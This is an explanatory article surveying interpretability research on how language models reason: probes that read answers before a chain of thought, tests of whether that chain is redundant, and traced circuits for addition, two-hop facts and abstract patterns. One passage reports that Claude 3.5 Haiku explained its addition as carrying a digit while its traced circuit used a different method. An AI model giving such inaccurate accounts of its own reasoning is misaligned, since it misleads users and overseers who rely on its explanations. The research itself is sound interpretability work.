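### Planning before the first step

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used probes to test whether a model plans its solution to a school mathematics problem. They trained a small model from scratch on problems generated by a program, so they could be sure it had never seen the test problems. The sentences of each problem came in random order, and many described quantities that weren't needed for the answer. To keep the arithmetic easy, numbers wrapped round to 0 after 22, so 17 + 13 made 7.

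The worked solutions in the training data included only the steps needed for the answer, and none had more than 21 operations. The model learned to solve nearly all problems of that length, and it still solved 84% of those with 32 operations. It hardly ever calculated anything the answer didn't need, except when the researchers swapped in a different question.

For a simple example, take X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, with the question "What is Y?" Ye and colleagues trained six probes. Once the model has written that X is 5, the correct readings for E and Y are these:

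| What the probe reads | E | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer require it? | No | Yes |
| Does it depend on X? | Yes | Yes |
| Has the model computed it? | No | No |
| What is its value? | None yet | None yet |
| Could the model compute it next? | Yes | Yes |
| Could the model compute it next, and does the answer require it? | No | Yes |

Before the model had written any steps, a probe predicted which quantities the answer required with 99.6% accuracy on 21-step problems and 95.5% on 32-step ones. High accuracy can be misleading here, because always predicting "no" would score 83% on dependence and 92% on the last question in the table. Ye and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on only the cases where the correct label was "yes". On the last question, the probe got 98.4% of these right on 21-step problems and 90.4% on 32-step ones.

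Some of this resembles how a careful pupil plans. The model seemed to pick out what it needed before it started, and to keep track of what it had computed and what it could compute next. But it did this without writing anything, whereas a pupil would usually work backwards from the question on paper. The activations also seemed to contain dependencies between quantities irrelevant to the question, even before the question came. Ye and colleagues consider this unlike human problem-solving, but they rely on earlier work for how people solve problems and did not test any people themselves.

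The model may work backwards internally from the question. In a 20-layer network, the probe could identify required quantities close to the question from early layers, but could identify those several steps away only from deeper layers. This internal plan also seems connected to the model's mistakes. When the researchers replaced the question in harder problems, the model sometimes computed quantities it didn't need. In about four out of five of these cases, the probe had wrongly classified the quantity as required.

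The evidence that the model tracks irrelevant dependencies is weaker than it looks. To probe for a quantity, the researchers slightly adjusted how the network takes in tokens, added the quantity's name to the end of the text, and ran the network on the result. The network could have worked out the dependency at that point instead of beforehand. The model's short solutions are independent evidence that it identifies the quantities it needs, but nothing in its behaviour shows that it tracks the others.

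### Hidden steps in logic and algebra

Other researchers have looked for the steps of a proof. *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (2023) describes recovering a "reasoning tree" from the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The tree shows which statements are used to reach each conclusion. The researchers kept their probe simple so that it wouldn't learn to do the task itself.

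*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) uses a probe that needs no training. The models had to judge whether a statement followed from given facts and rules, without writing any steps. The probe identified provable intermediate statements more reliably in models with more layers. This fits forward chaining, in which a solver starts from the facts and keeps adding whatever follows. Given A, "if A then B" and "if B then C", it would add B and then C.

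Instead of writing a chain of thought, some experimental models pass lists of numbers from one step to the next. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examines one of them on two-step algebra problems in which all values were whole numbers from 0 to 49. A linear probe could read the result of the first step before the model gave its final answer.

### How early can a probe read the answer?

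A probe can also read the final answer itself. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tried this on five small models that were not reasoning models. They took the activation at the last token before the chain of thought and predicted which answer the model would give at the end of it. They report a score called AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The results for Google's Gemma 2 9B show the general pattern:

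| Task | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | AUC before the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging whether an action is acceptable | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging whether a sports report is plausible | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Working out the order of objects | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The less the chain of thought helped, the better the probe could predict the answer in advance.

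Reasoning models show a similar split between easy and hard questions. Boppana and colleagues found that plain linear probes did little better than guessing on long chains, so they used a probe that combines the activations of all the tokens so far. On a test of general knowledge, the probe's confidence in DeepSeek-R1's final answer stayed at or above 90% from the start in 215 of 522 chains. In one of these chains, the model wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed the same. On graduate-level science questions, the probe began near chance and improved gradually.

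"Aha" moments and changes of direction occurred about 2 times per 100 steps in the confident chains, compared with 4.5 in the others. The difference is clear, but smaller than the phrase "almost exclusively" in the paper's abstract suggests. These events also didn't reliably occur close to the point where the probe's reading changed.

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 tasks and gives the clearest case of an answer that isn't in the model at the start. In one task, a model had to say whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a row of digits. Qwen3-32B counted through the row in its chain of thought. After the second-to-last digit, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51, about the same as a coin toss. After the last digit, it gave 0.94. The model had the whole row from the beginning, so it apparently had not worked out the answer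 until it counted. On knowledge questions, the probe found a rough signal of the answer within the first few tokens.

The point where an answer settles depends on the model as well as the task. Scalena and colleagues located this point by cutting reasoning chains short. They found that it typically came after 13% to 23% of the tokens in a Gemma 4 model and after 43% to 68% in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Probes could usually detect it from the activations.

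Decisions about what to do can also be readable early. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, gave two small reasoning models requests that they could answer directly or by calling a tool, such as a function that sets the volume. Before the first token of the chain of thought, a linear probe predicted whether the model would call a tool with an AUC above 0.9. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports the opposite for a model choosing between acting and abstaining. Three quarters of the way through the chain, its decision was no more readable from the activations than from the text alone, with an AUC of about 0.65, which rose to 0.98 by the end.

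A probe can also predict whether an answer is right. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split chains of thought into stretches that each ended in a possible answer. On competition mathematics, a probe's predictions of whether that answer would be correct were accurate 65% of the time a tenth of the way into the stretch, and 79% of the time at the end. Probes trained on mathematics did poorly on logic puzzles, with an AUC as low as 0.56, though even a probe trained on those puzzles reached only 0.67.

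### Does an early answer make the rest redundant?

If a probe can read the answer at the start and the model gives the same answer at the end, there is good reason to suspect that the text in between is redundant, especially when cutting it out doesn't change the answer.

A model's chain of reasoning may affect its decision even when a probe can predict that decision beforehand. A doctor may suspect flu when a patient walks in, order a test and then diagnose flu. Her first impression predicted the diagnosis, but a different test result would have changed her mind. In the experiment by Esakkiraja and colleagues, the decision readable before the chain matched the final one just over 80% of the time. The chain may have changed the decision in some of the remaining cases, and nobody could have known beforehand which ones. The early signal also became harder to read about 5% of the way into the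 chain before it recovered, which would be odd if the decision were already settled.

Xu and colleagues found that on almost all their tasks, the answer a probe could read at the start of the chain was correct less often than the answer the model gave when it had to respond immediately. They describe the early signal as a vague impression rather than the result of a plan. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) distinguishes between an answer being available and being stable. In the models it examines, the right answer could be readable while later steps were still making it more stable.

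Scalena and colleagues, whose results make the strongest case for redundancy, caution that the later text might still adjust the model's confidence or help with a follow-up question. They also measured the answer a model gives when forced to stop, which may not be the answer it would have given if allowed to continue.

### What is the probe reading?

All of this assumes that the probe detects what its designers think it detects. Xu and colleagues trained a probe to predict the length of the chain of thought, and its success on the digit-counting task doesn't show that the model had planned every step. A longer row of digits takes longer to count, so the probe only had to detect the length of the question. *Before the Choice* (2026) reports catching a similar problem in time. The plan was to probe for the outcome of an option that a model rejects, but in all 300 trial problems this outcome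 matched the smallest reward printed in the question.

A newer objection is that an answer probe may read the word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, used invented logic problems with several possible answers. They trained one probe to read the next candidate named and another to read the final answer, both at the token just before a model first mentioned a wrong candidate. For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time and the second 22.1%, compared with 18.6% for guessing. The final answer became easy to read only just before the model wrote it, and sixteen tokens earlier the probe was at chance.

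This can't explain every early reading. Han and colleagues also tested a related model in its reasoning mode on general knowledge questions, using a different type of probe, and the final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. That fits what Boppana and colleagues found on similar questions. Their own two experiments differed in too many ways for Han and colleagues to say what reversed the result.

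### Training a probe on nonsense

A probe may also learn the task itself. If an activation contains everything in the question, a powerful enough probe could work out the answer from it even if the model never did. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of an early language model called ELMo. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that had nothing to do with grammar. "Dog" might always be a 17 and "run" always a 3. They trained the same kinds of probe on these labels, which a probe can get right only by memorising which word goes with which label. The difference is the probe's selectivity:

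$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real labels. But the neural network does nearly as well on nonsense labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Hewitt and Liang raised its selectivity to 16.6 by making it much smaller, with hardly any loss of accuracy. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that when selectivity is low, we can't tell from a probe's accuracy whether the activations contain the information.

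*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether a probe's success on a control task's random labels is always due to the probe, since the activations may make such labels easy to learn.

Probes trained on chains of thought need a control for position as well as vocabulary. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers copied activations from a chain of thought into a run where the model had to answer at once, and trained probes to predict when this would produce the right answer. Activations from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could have scored well just by recognising each activation's position. As a control, the researchers trained other probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. The real probes' AUC was higher by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

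### Readable but unused

Even a perfect and highly selective probe shows only that the information is there. Go back to the probe with weights $w = (4, -2)$, and imagine that the rest of the network uses the activation only through the sum $h_1 + 2h_2$. Start with the activation (0.1, 0.6) and add 0.3 times $w$:

$$(0.1,\ 0.6) + 0.3 \times (4,\ -2) = (1.3,\ 0.0)$$

The probe's reading jumps from 0.14 to 0.99, which now indicates that the model has computed the 36. But the sum that the rest of the network uses is 1.3 both before the change (0.1 + 1.2) and after it (1.3 + 0), so the model's answer stays the same. The probe had found a real feature of the activation that the model never used. Further probing would not reveal this, so researchers need an intervention, a deliberate change to the activation to see whether the answer changes.

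The usual intervention is steering. Researchers average the activations from cases where the model chose "yes", subtract the average for "no", and add a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model runs. At full strength, Esakkiraja and colleagues reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions about tools this way, depending on the model, the test and the direction. Steering along an unrelated direction reversed none. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Normally the model replied that it couldn't play music. Under steering, it wrote a chain of thought that justified setting the volume to 100.

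Cox and colleagues got similar results with their small models. When they steered one model towards calling a sports report plausible, it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Steering along the probe's direction changed more answers than strong steering in a random direction. The random steering changed up to about half, as one would expect if the model had started answering "yes" or "no" at random.

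Neither experiment shows that the early decision fixed the outcome, because the researchers kept steering the model while it wrote its chain of thought and its answer. The steering may therefore have influenced the final choice directly. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer begins.

They also found what may be a real case of information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use. In the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, a probe could predict the model's answers to questions about anachronisms before the chain of thought, but steering hardly changed those answers. Cox and colleagues suspect that reasoning models depend more on what they write. The steering method may also have been wrong for this model, since Esakkiraja and colleagues left GPT-OSS-20B out of their own steering tests because they thought its design required a different technique.

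Steering a yes-or-no decision reveals little about the steps that led to it. A more informative test for the egg problem would be to replace the activations that carry the 36 with ones that carry 48, and see whether the model answers 42. Brauer and colleagues ran a similar test when they swapped activations between problems at rows of dots, and the model sometimes gave the other problem's answer. An answer of 42 would show that the model uses the intermediate result, but not how it multiplied 3 by 12. Researchers can find that out only by tracing the circuit that does the multiplication.

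## What computations have been found inside models?

A circuit is a set of components inside a model that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers trace a circuit by finding the components that affect the answer, working out how they influence one another, and then suppressing or swapping them to see whether the answer changes as predicted. The main components are attention heads, which copy information between tokens, and artificial neurons, which process the information at each token.

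Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, searched for components by swapping activations between problems. For example, Meta's Llama3-8B correctly answers 226 − 68 with 158. The researchers ran it on an unrelated problem, such as 21 + 17, and saved its activations. They then ran the subtraction again with one component's activation replaced by the saved one. If the component matters, the answer should shift from 158 towards 38. They measured the effect as

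$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(38) - P(38)}{P(38)} + \frac{P(158) - P^*(158)}{P^*(158)}\right]$$

where $P$ is the probability of an answer before the swap and $P^*$ the probability after it. If the swap raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowers that of 158 from 0.90 to 0.60, the effect is (2 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.25. A component that plays no part in the calculation would score about 0.

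The few attention heads that mattered copied the two numbers and the operation to the last token, where neurons in the later layers produced the answer. When the researchers replaced every activation outside this circuit with its average, the circuit still accounted for 96% of the model's performance.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used another method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate Claude's neuron layers using 30 million "features", many of which respond to something a person can name, such as Texas. For each prompt, they graphed which features strengthened which others. The graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. They tested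 it by changing the corresponding activity in Claude itself, and they labeled the features before seeing the results.

### Adding 36 and 59 along two paths

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. On one, features for "near 36" and "near 60" lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92". On the other, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" lead to a feature for "the sum ends in 5". Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

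Combining the paths gives the right answer as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. An estimate of 89 would have led to 85. The circuit doesn't carry a 1, because the rough estimate already includes what a carry would add. The only part of the method that matches addition as taught in school is that Claude has memorised what 6 + 9 ends in.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the circuit for its answer in that same conversation and found the two paths again. Claude had described a correct way to do the sum, but not the way it had used. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to write explanations by imitating those in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process that adjusted its connections. Claude gave this explanation after the answer,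 so the result doesn't show that a chain of thought written beforehand would be equally wrong.

The "6 + 9" feature is more general than a stored answer to one sum. It also became active in a list of references, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 + 9", the model predicted 1998. A feature can also supply an intermediate result. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 normally lead the model towards the answer 9, but other features detect the multiplication that follows, and the model uses the 9 to get 27.

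### Numbers on a clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models that anyone can download: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They found that the models represent a number partly as positions on several circles, like the hand of a clock. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. To add two numbers on a clock, you add their angles and ignore full turns:

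| Clock | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 positions, 36° apart | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° after a full turn | 5 |
| 100 positions, 3.6° apart | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The larger clock gives the whole answer, but an error of less than 4° would turn 95 into 94 or 96. The smaller one, which gives only the last digit, is still right with an error of up to 18°. Together they are more reliable than either alone, much like Claude's two paths.

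The models also represent a number's size along a line, which can distinguish 37 from 137. A circle stretched along a line makes a spiral, or helix. For each clock with $T$ positions, the position of the number $a$ is

$$\left(a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right)$$

To test whether the models use this helix, the researchers ran a problem with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation with the right number's position on the fitted helix. In GPT-J, this shifted the answer by 7.2 on their scale, compared with 8.3 when they used the right number's real activation and 3.1 when they used a fitted curve without circles. The helix therefore contains most of what the model uses to add.

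They also identified where in GPT-J the work takes place. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers together. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. But the researchers couldn't isolate the operation that combines the two helices. They suspect that the model uses a rule from trigonometry:

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$$

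The most important step in the clock method is therefore still a hypothesis. The helix for the sum also had less influence on Llama3.1-8B than on the other two models, so Llama3.1-8B may also use methods other than the clock.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues examined two of the same models and reached a less tidy conclusion. In Llama3-8B, they found that about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough for arithmetic. Many of these neurons followed a simple pattern. One was active in subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even or fell within a certain range.

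Each neuron gives the right answer only a little support. For 226 − 68, several neurons favour sets of numbers that include 158, and 158 gets the most support overall. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" and say it is neither an algorithm nor a memory of every sum. They could assign 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of heuristic.

To test this account, the researchers switched off one type of heuristic at a time. Accuracy started at about 95% and fell by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that the heuristic should help with. It fell less on other problems. The drop wasn't larger because other heuristics still supported the right answer. The researchers also found that problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons than problems it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer less support in total.

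The heuristics and the clocks could describe the same thing. For example, a neuron that responds to even numbers effectively responds to where a number falls on the two-position clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activity of GPT-J's most important neurons with curves based on the clocks, which preserved about 75% of the performance achieved with the real activity. Nikankin and colleagues regard such repeating patterns as only part of the mechanism.

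### How this differs from school addition

School addition repeats the same few steps for every column, so it works for numbers of any length. The circuits above are general over a smaller range. A few thousand neurons handle all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, including any that never appeared in training, though GPT-J got 80.5% of these sums right and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%. For longer numbers, Claude would need a more precise estimate or more steps, and a clock would need more positions.

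| Method | How it gets 36 + 59 | What longer numbers require |
|---|---|---|
| School addition | Write 5, carry 1; 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | The same steps, repeated |
| Claude's two paths | Near 92 and ends in 5 | A more precise estimate, or extra steps |
| Clocks | Add the angles | Larger clocks, or extra steps |
| Bag of heuristics | Many neurons each give 95 some support | More heuristics |

One reason for the difference is that these models process a number such as 226 as a single token rather than as columns of digits. Nikankin and colleagues warn that a model that processes one digit at a time may work differently.

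Small models can learn to carry. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes one trained only on multiplication, with a space before each digit of the answer. The model used the space to hold the carry for the next digit. According to the paper, large models differ because ordinary training text never forced them to carry systematically. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) breaks a model's addition of five-digit numbers into adding a column, using a carry and passing a carry on. However, the researchers took these subtasks from human arithmetic and then looked for them in the model, so they could more easily miss a method that people don't use.

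*The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that when a large model adds several numbers, its activations cluster by the digit it is about to output, and each cluster divides further by the carry coming into that column. The activations therefore contain information about carries, but the model could get that information either from a rough estimate or by working through the columns.

Mistakes offer a clue to which it is. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all did poorly at adding two very long numbers. Depending on the model, 63% to 92% of the errors came from lining up the digits wrongly or from "close carries", in which a column adds up to 9 and the model carries, or adds up to 10 and it doesn't. For example, carrying from the last column in 428 + 351 gives 789 instead of 779. A pupil who knows that 8 + 1 is 9 has no reason to carry, whereas a model making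 a rough estimate could easily get 10 instead of 9. The study examined only answers, so this explanation remains a guess. The close-carry errors are also largely what we would expect if a model had the same chance of error on each close carry, like the imagined solver of the Tower of Hanoi.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by joining two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. But Dallas and Austin often appear in the same texts, so the model could also have learned to associate them directly.

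Lindsey and colleagues found two routes by which a model identified the capital of the state containing Dallas. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". A more direct route from Dallas to "Austin" operated at the same time.

Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas ones and led Claude to name the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it answer with something other than a capital. These results show that the components matter, but disrupting a model can change its answer in many ways, so the researchers also made a swap that should produce one particular answer. They recorded the California features from a sentence about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features in the sentence about Dallas and activated the California ones instead, Claude answered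 "Sacramento".

Replacing Texas with California inside Claude made it answer with California's capital. This is hard to explain without an intermediate step, because the swap shouldn't have had that effect if Claude had only associated Dallas with Austin. Claude took this step without writing anything down, so a probe that detects such a step can be detecting a real computation.

The same method revealed an intermediate step in Claude's answer to a medical question. The prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested visual disturbances. Its features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, had become active although the prompt didn't mention the condition. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude instead suggested loss of appetite, which fits gallbladder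 problems, which it had also represented.

Models don't always join facts like this. In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022), Ofir Press and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on questions that combine two facts. Even when a model could answer both parts separately, it failed on the combined question about 40% of the time, and that rate was no lower for larger models. In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Mikita Balesni and colleagues taught models pairs of invented facts in separate documents. The models knew each fact but couldn't combine the two without a chain of thought.

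These results are consistent with the Dallas result, which shows that Claude can join two facts internally but doesn't show that it usually does. The two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, are also among the best-known of their kind.

Claude can also plan ahead. When asked to continue a rhyme after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it wrote the second line, and when the researchers changed those features at that point, the line ended differently. They found such features in about half of the poems they examined. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the work, compares this with a mathematics example in which Claude settled on the result before finding steps that led to it. Planning backwards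 is useful for rhyming, but in mathematics it can produce a justification for a wrong answer.

### Cat, moon, cat

A model might answer questions about cities by remembering which words go together. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, avoided this by using random words. They gave Llama3-70B two examples of a pattern and an unfinished third, such as "cat moon cat, lamp tree lamp, spoon river", where the next word should be "spoon". After "cat moon moon, lamp tree tree, spoon river", it should be "river". The model got 95% of such problems right, which it can't have done by remembering word associations. Psychologists have used similar patterns, called ABA and ABB, to argue that seven-month-old infants learn abstract rules.

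The researchers found three groups of attention heads that work one after another:

1. In the early layers, heads compare the third word of each example with the two before it and mark it as A or B. The second "cat" becomes an A.
2. In the middle layers, heads use these marks to predict that the missing word is also an A.
3. In the later layers, heads find the word that has the role of A in the unfinished example and copy it, which gives "spoon".

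A and B work like variables in algebra, because the same rule applies whatever words replace them. To show that the heads represent a word's role and not the word itself, Yang and colleagues compared "cat moon cat" with "moon cat cat". The last word is "cat" in both, but it is an A in the first example and a B in the second. When they moved activations from one example to the other, the model's preference shifted towards the other rule's answer. Switching off the most important heads of any of the three kinds quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When they switched off the least important heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to get the same effect.

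Yang and colleagues say this is "strikingly at odds" with calling models engines of approximate retrieval, Kambhampati's preferred description. They seem to be right about this task, because there is no stored answer close to "spoon river spoon" to retrieve. But the task is very simple, and the result doesn't show that the same heads help a model plan or prove a theorem. The variables also weren't perfectly abstract, since the first two groups of heads retained some information about the particular words. The researchers suggest this might explain content effects, such as accepting the argument about oaks but not the one about palms.

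Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small models on the same kind of pattern to find out when such a mechanism develops. They calculated the average activation at the third word for each rule, $e_A$ for ABA and $e_B$ for ABB. Then they changed the activation $z$ on a new ABA problem:

$$z \leftarrow z - e_A + e_B$$

If the model uses an abstract role, it should now answer as if the rule were ABB. Almost none of the answers flipped with 200 different training examples, but all of them did with 100,000.

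In another experiment, every model answered nearly all ordinary test problems correctly, so the test couldn't distinguish models that had learned the rule from those that had learned a shortcut. When any word could be an A or a B in training, 98% of the answers flipped. When each word always had the same role, the model could succeed by learning which words were As and which were Bs, and almost none flipped. With a small vocabulary, models trained on fixed roles also failed when the researchers reversed those roles.

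Models that learn the same rule can apply it differently. Like Llama3-70B, Li and Webb's models had heads that marked words as A or B. Llama3-70B then used its other two groups of heads to choose the answer, whereas Li and Webb's models transformed the activation at the last token.

### Do neural networks need symbols?

These findings bear on an old debate about the human mind. Anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that the mind must therefore combine symbols according to rules, and that the neural networks of the time were poor models of the mind because they didn't combine symbols this way.

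*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) argues that people's ability to combine familiar elements in new ways, produce new sentences and learn from a few examples no longer proves that human minds use symbols, because modern neural networks can do these things too. For example, about 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 wrote had a grammatical structure that didn't appear in its training text. The paper proposes that symbols describe the problems that people and networks solve (Marr's computational level), while networks may provide a better account of the procedure for solving them.

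The authors acknowledge several gaps between networks and people. A misspelling or a change of tone can still alter a model's behaviour unexpectedly. Leading models learn from trillions of words, whereas people need perhaps 10 to 100 million, and models trained on that little text do much worse. Many people also find rules hard to apply consistently, so the authors don't treat perfect consistency as the human standard.

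Their argument depends on what is inside the networks. If a network can handle "cats chase dogs" only because it has learned to process symbols, then the ability is still evidence for symbols, in people as well as in machines. Yang and colleagues, who also include Webb, say their result can be read as support for the older view that symbol processing is necessary, though networks can learn it. Griffiths and colleagues leave this question open. They expect networks to fall somewhere between implementing traditional symbols and doing something entirely different, and they call for more research on how networks work inside.

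McCoy has since worked on this question at Yale. In Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026), he compares the symbolic structure in a language model to a pointillist painting, in which patterns emerge from the dots only when you step back. The study is probably *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), which uses a method called DISCOVER to test whether an activation is close to a combination of symbols and roles. It builds on tensor product representations, an idea from 1990. For "dogs chase cats", such a representation is

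$$(\text{dogs} \otimes \text{chaser}) + (\text{cats} \otimes \text{chased})$$

Each word and each role is a list of numbers, and $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. Swapping "dogs" and "cats" gives a different total, so the network can represent who is chasing whom even though both sentences contain the same words. The paper reports that such structures closely approximate the activations of language models, and that using them to change the activations alters the models' behaviour as predicted. It covers arithmetic, logic, programming and language, a much wider range than ABA patterns. A close approximation doesn't show which operations the model performs on the symbols.

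### How much of a model this explains

Researchers have traced only a small and favourable sample of circuits. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the examples they present are the successes, and that even in these they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. Most of the prompts were short, and the models were small or are now old. In the arithmetic studies, every answer also had to be a single token.

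The experiments on sums, cities and word patterns trace a single pass through the network, but a reasoning model may make thousands of passes before it answers. It could write out a long addition column by column and use something like Claude's "6 + 9" feature only within each column. The whole procedure would then look much more like school addition than the circuit for any one pass does.

Researchers disagree about how soon they will understand larger systems. Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons can now be understood, even in models with trillions of parameters. A neuron in an early image-recognition network was famous for responding to both cats and cars. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape that both share. If most neurons make sense in this way, researchers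 could study them directly, without first training a second network to imitate the model. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the argument little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Even if researchers knew what each neuron responds to, they would still have to work out how the neurons produce a proof together.

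Scientists know even less about human circuits at this level of detail. Brain scans and studies of two people with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, suggest that logic puzzles and language depend on different networks in the brain (Dolan, 2026, *Neuroscientists demonstrate that logical reasoning does not require language*). This evidence helps identify which large regions are involved, but nobody can replace "Texas" with "California" in a person's brain and see whether she answers "Sacramento".

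Claims that models and people share a mechanism go beyond the evidence. The "wudsy" study compared the answers of people and models, not the procedures behind them. David Badre, a Brown University psychologist who didn't take part in the study, nevertheless told The Brown Daily Herald that it suggests networks are "relying on similar underlying computations".
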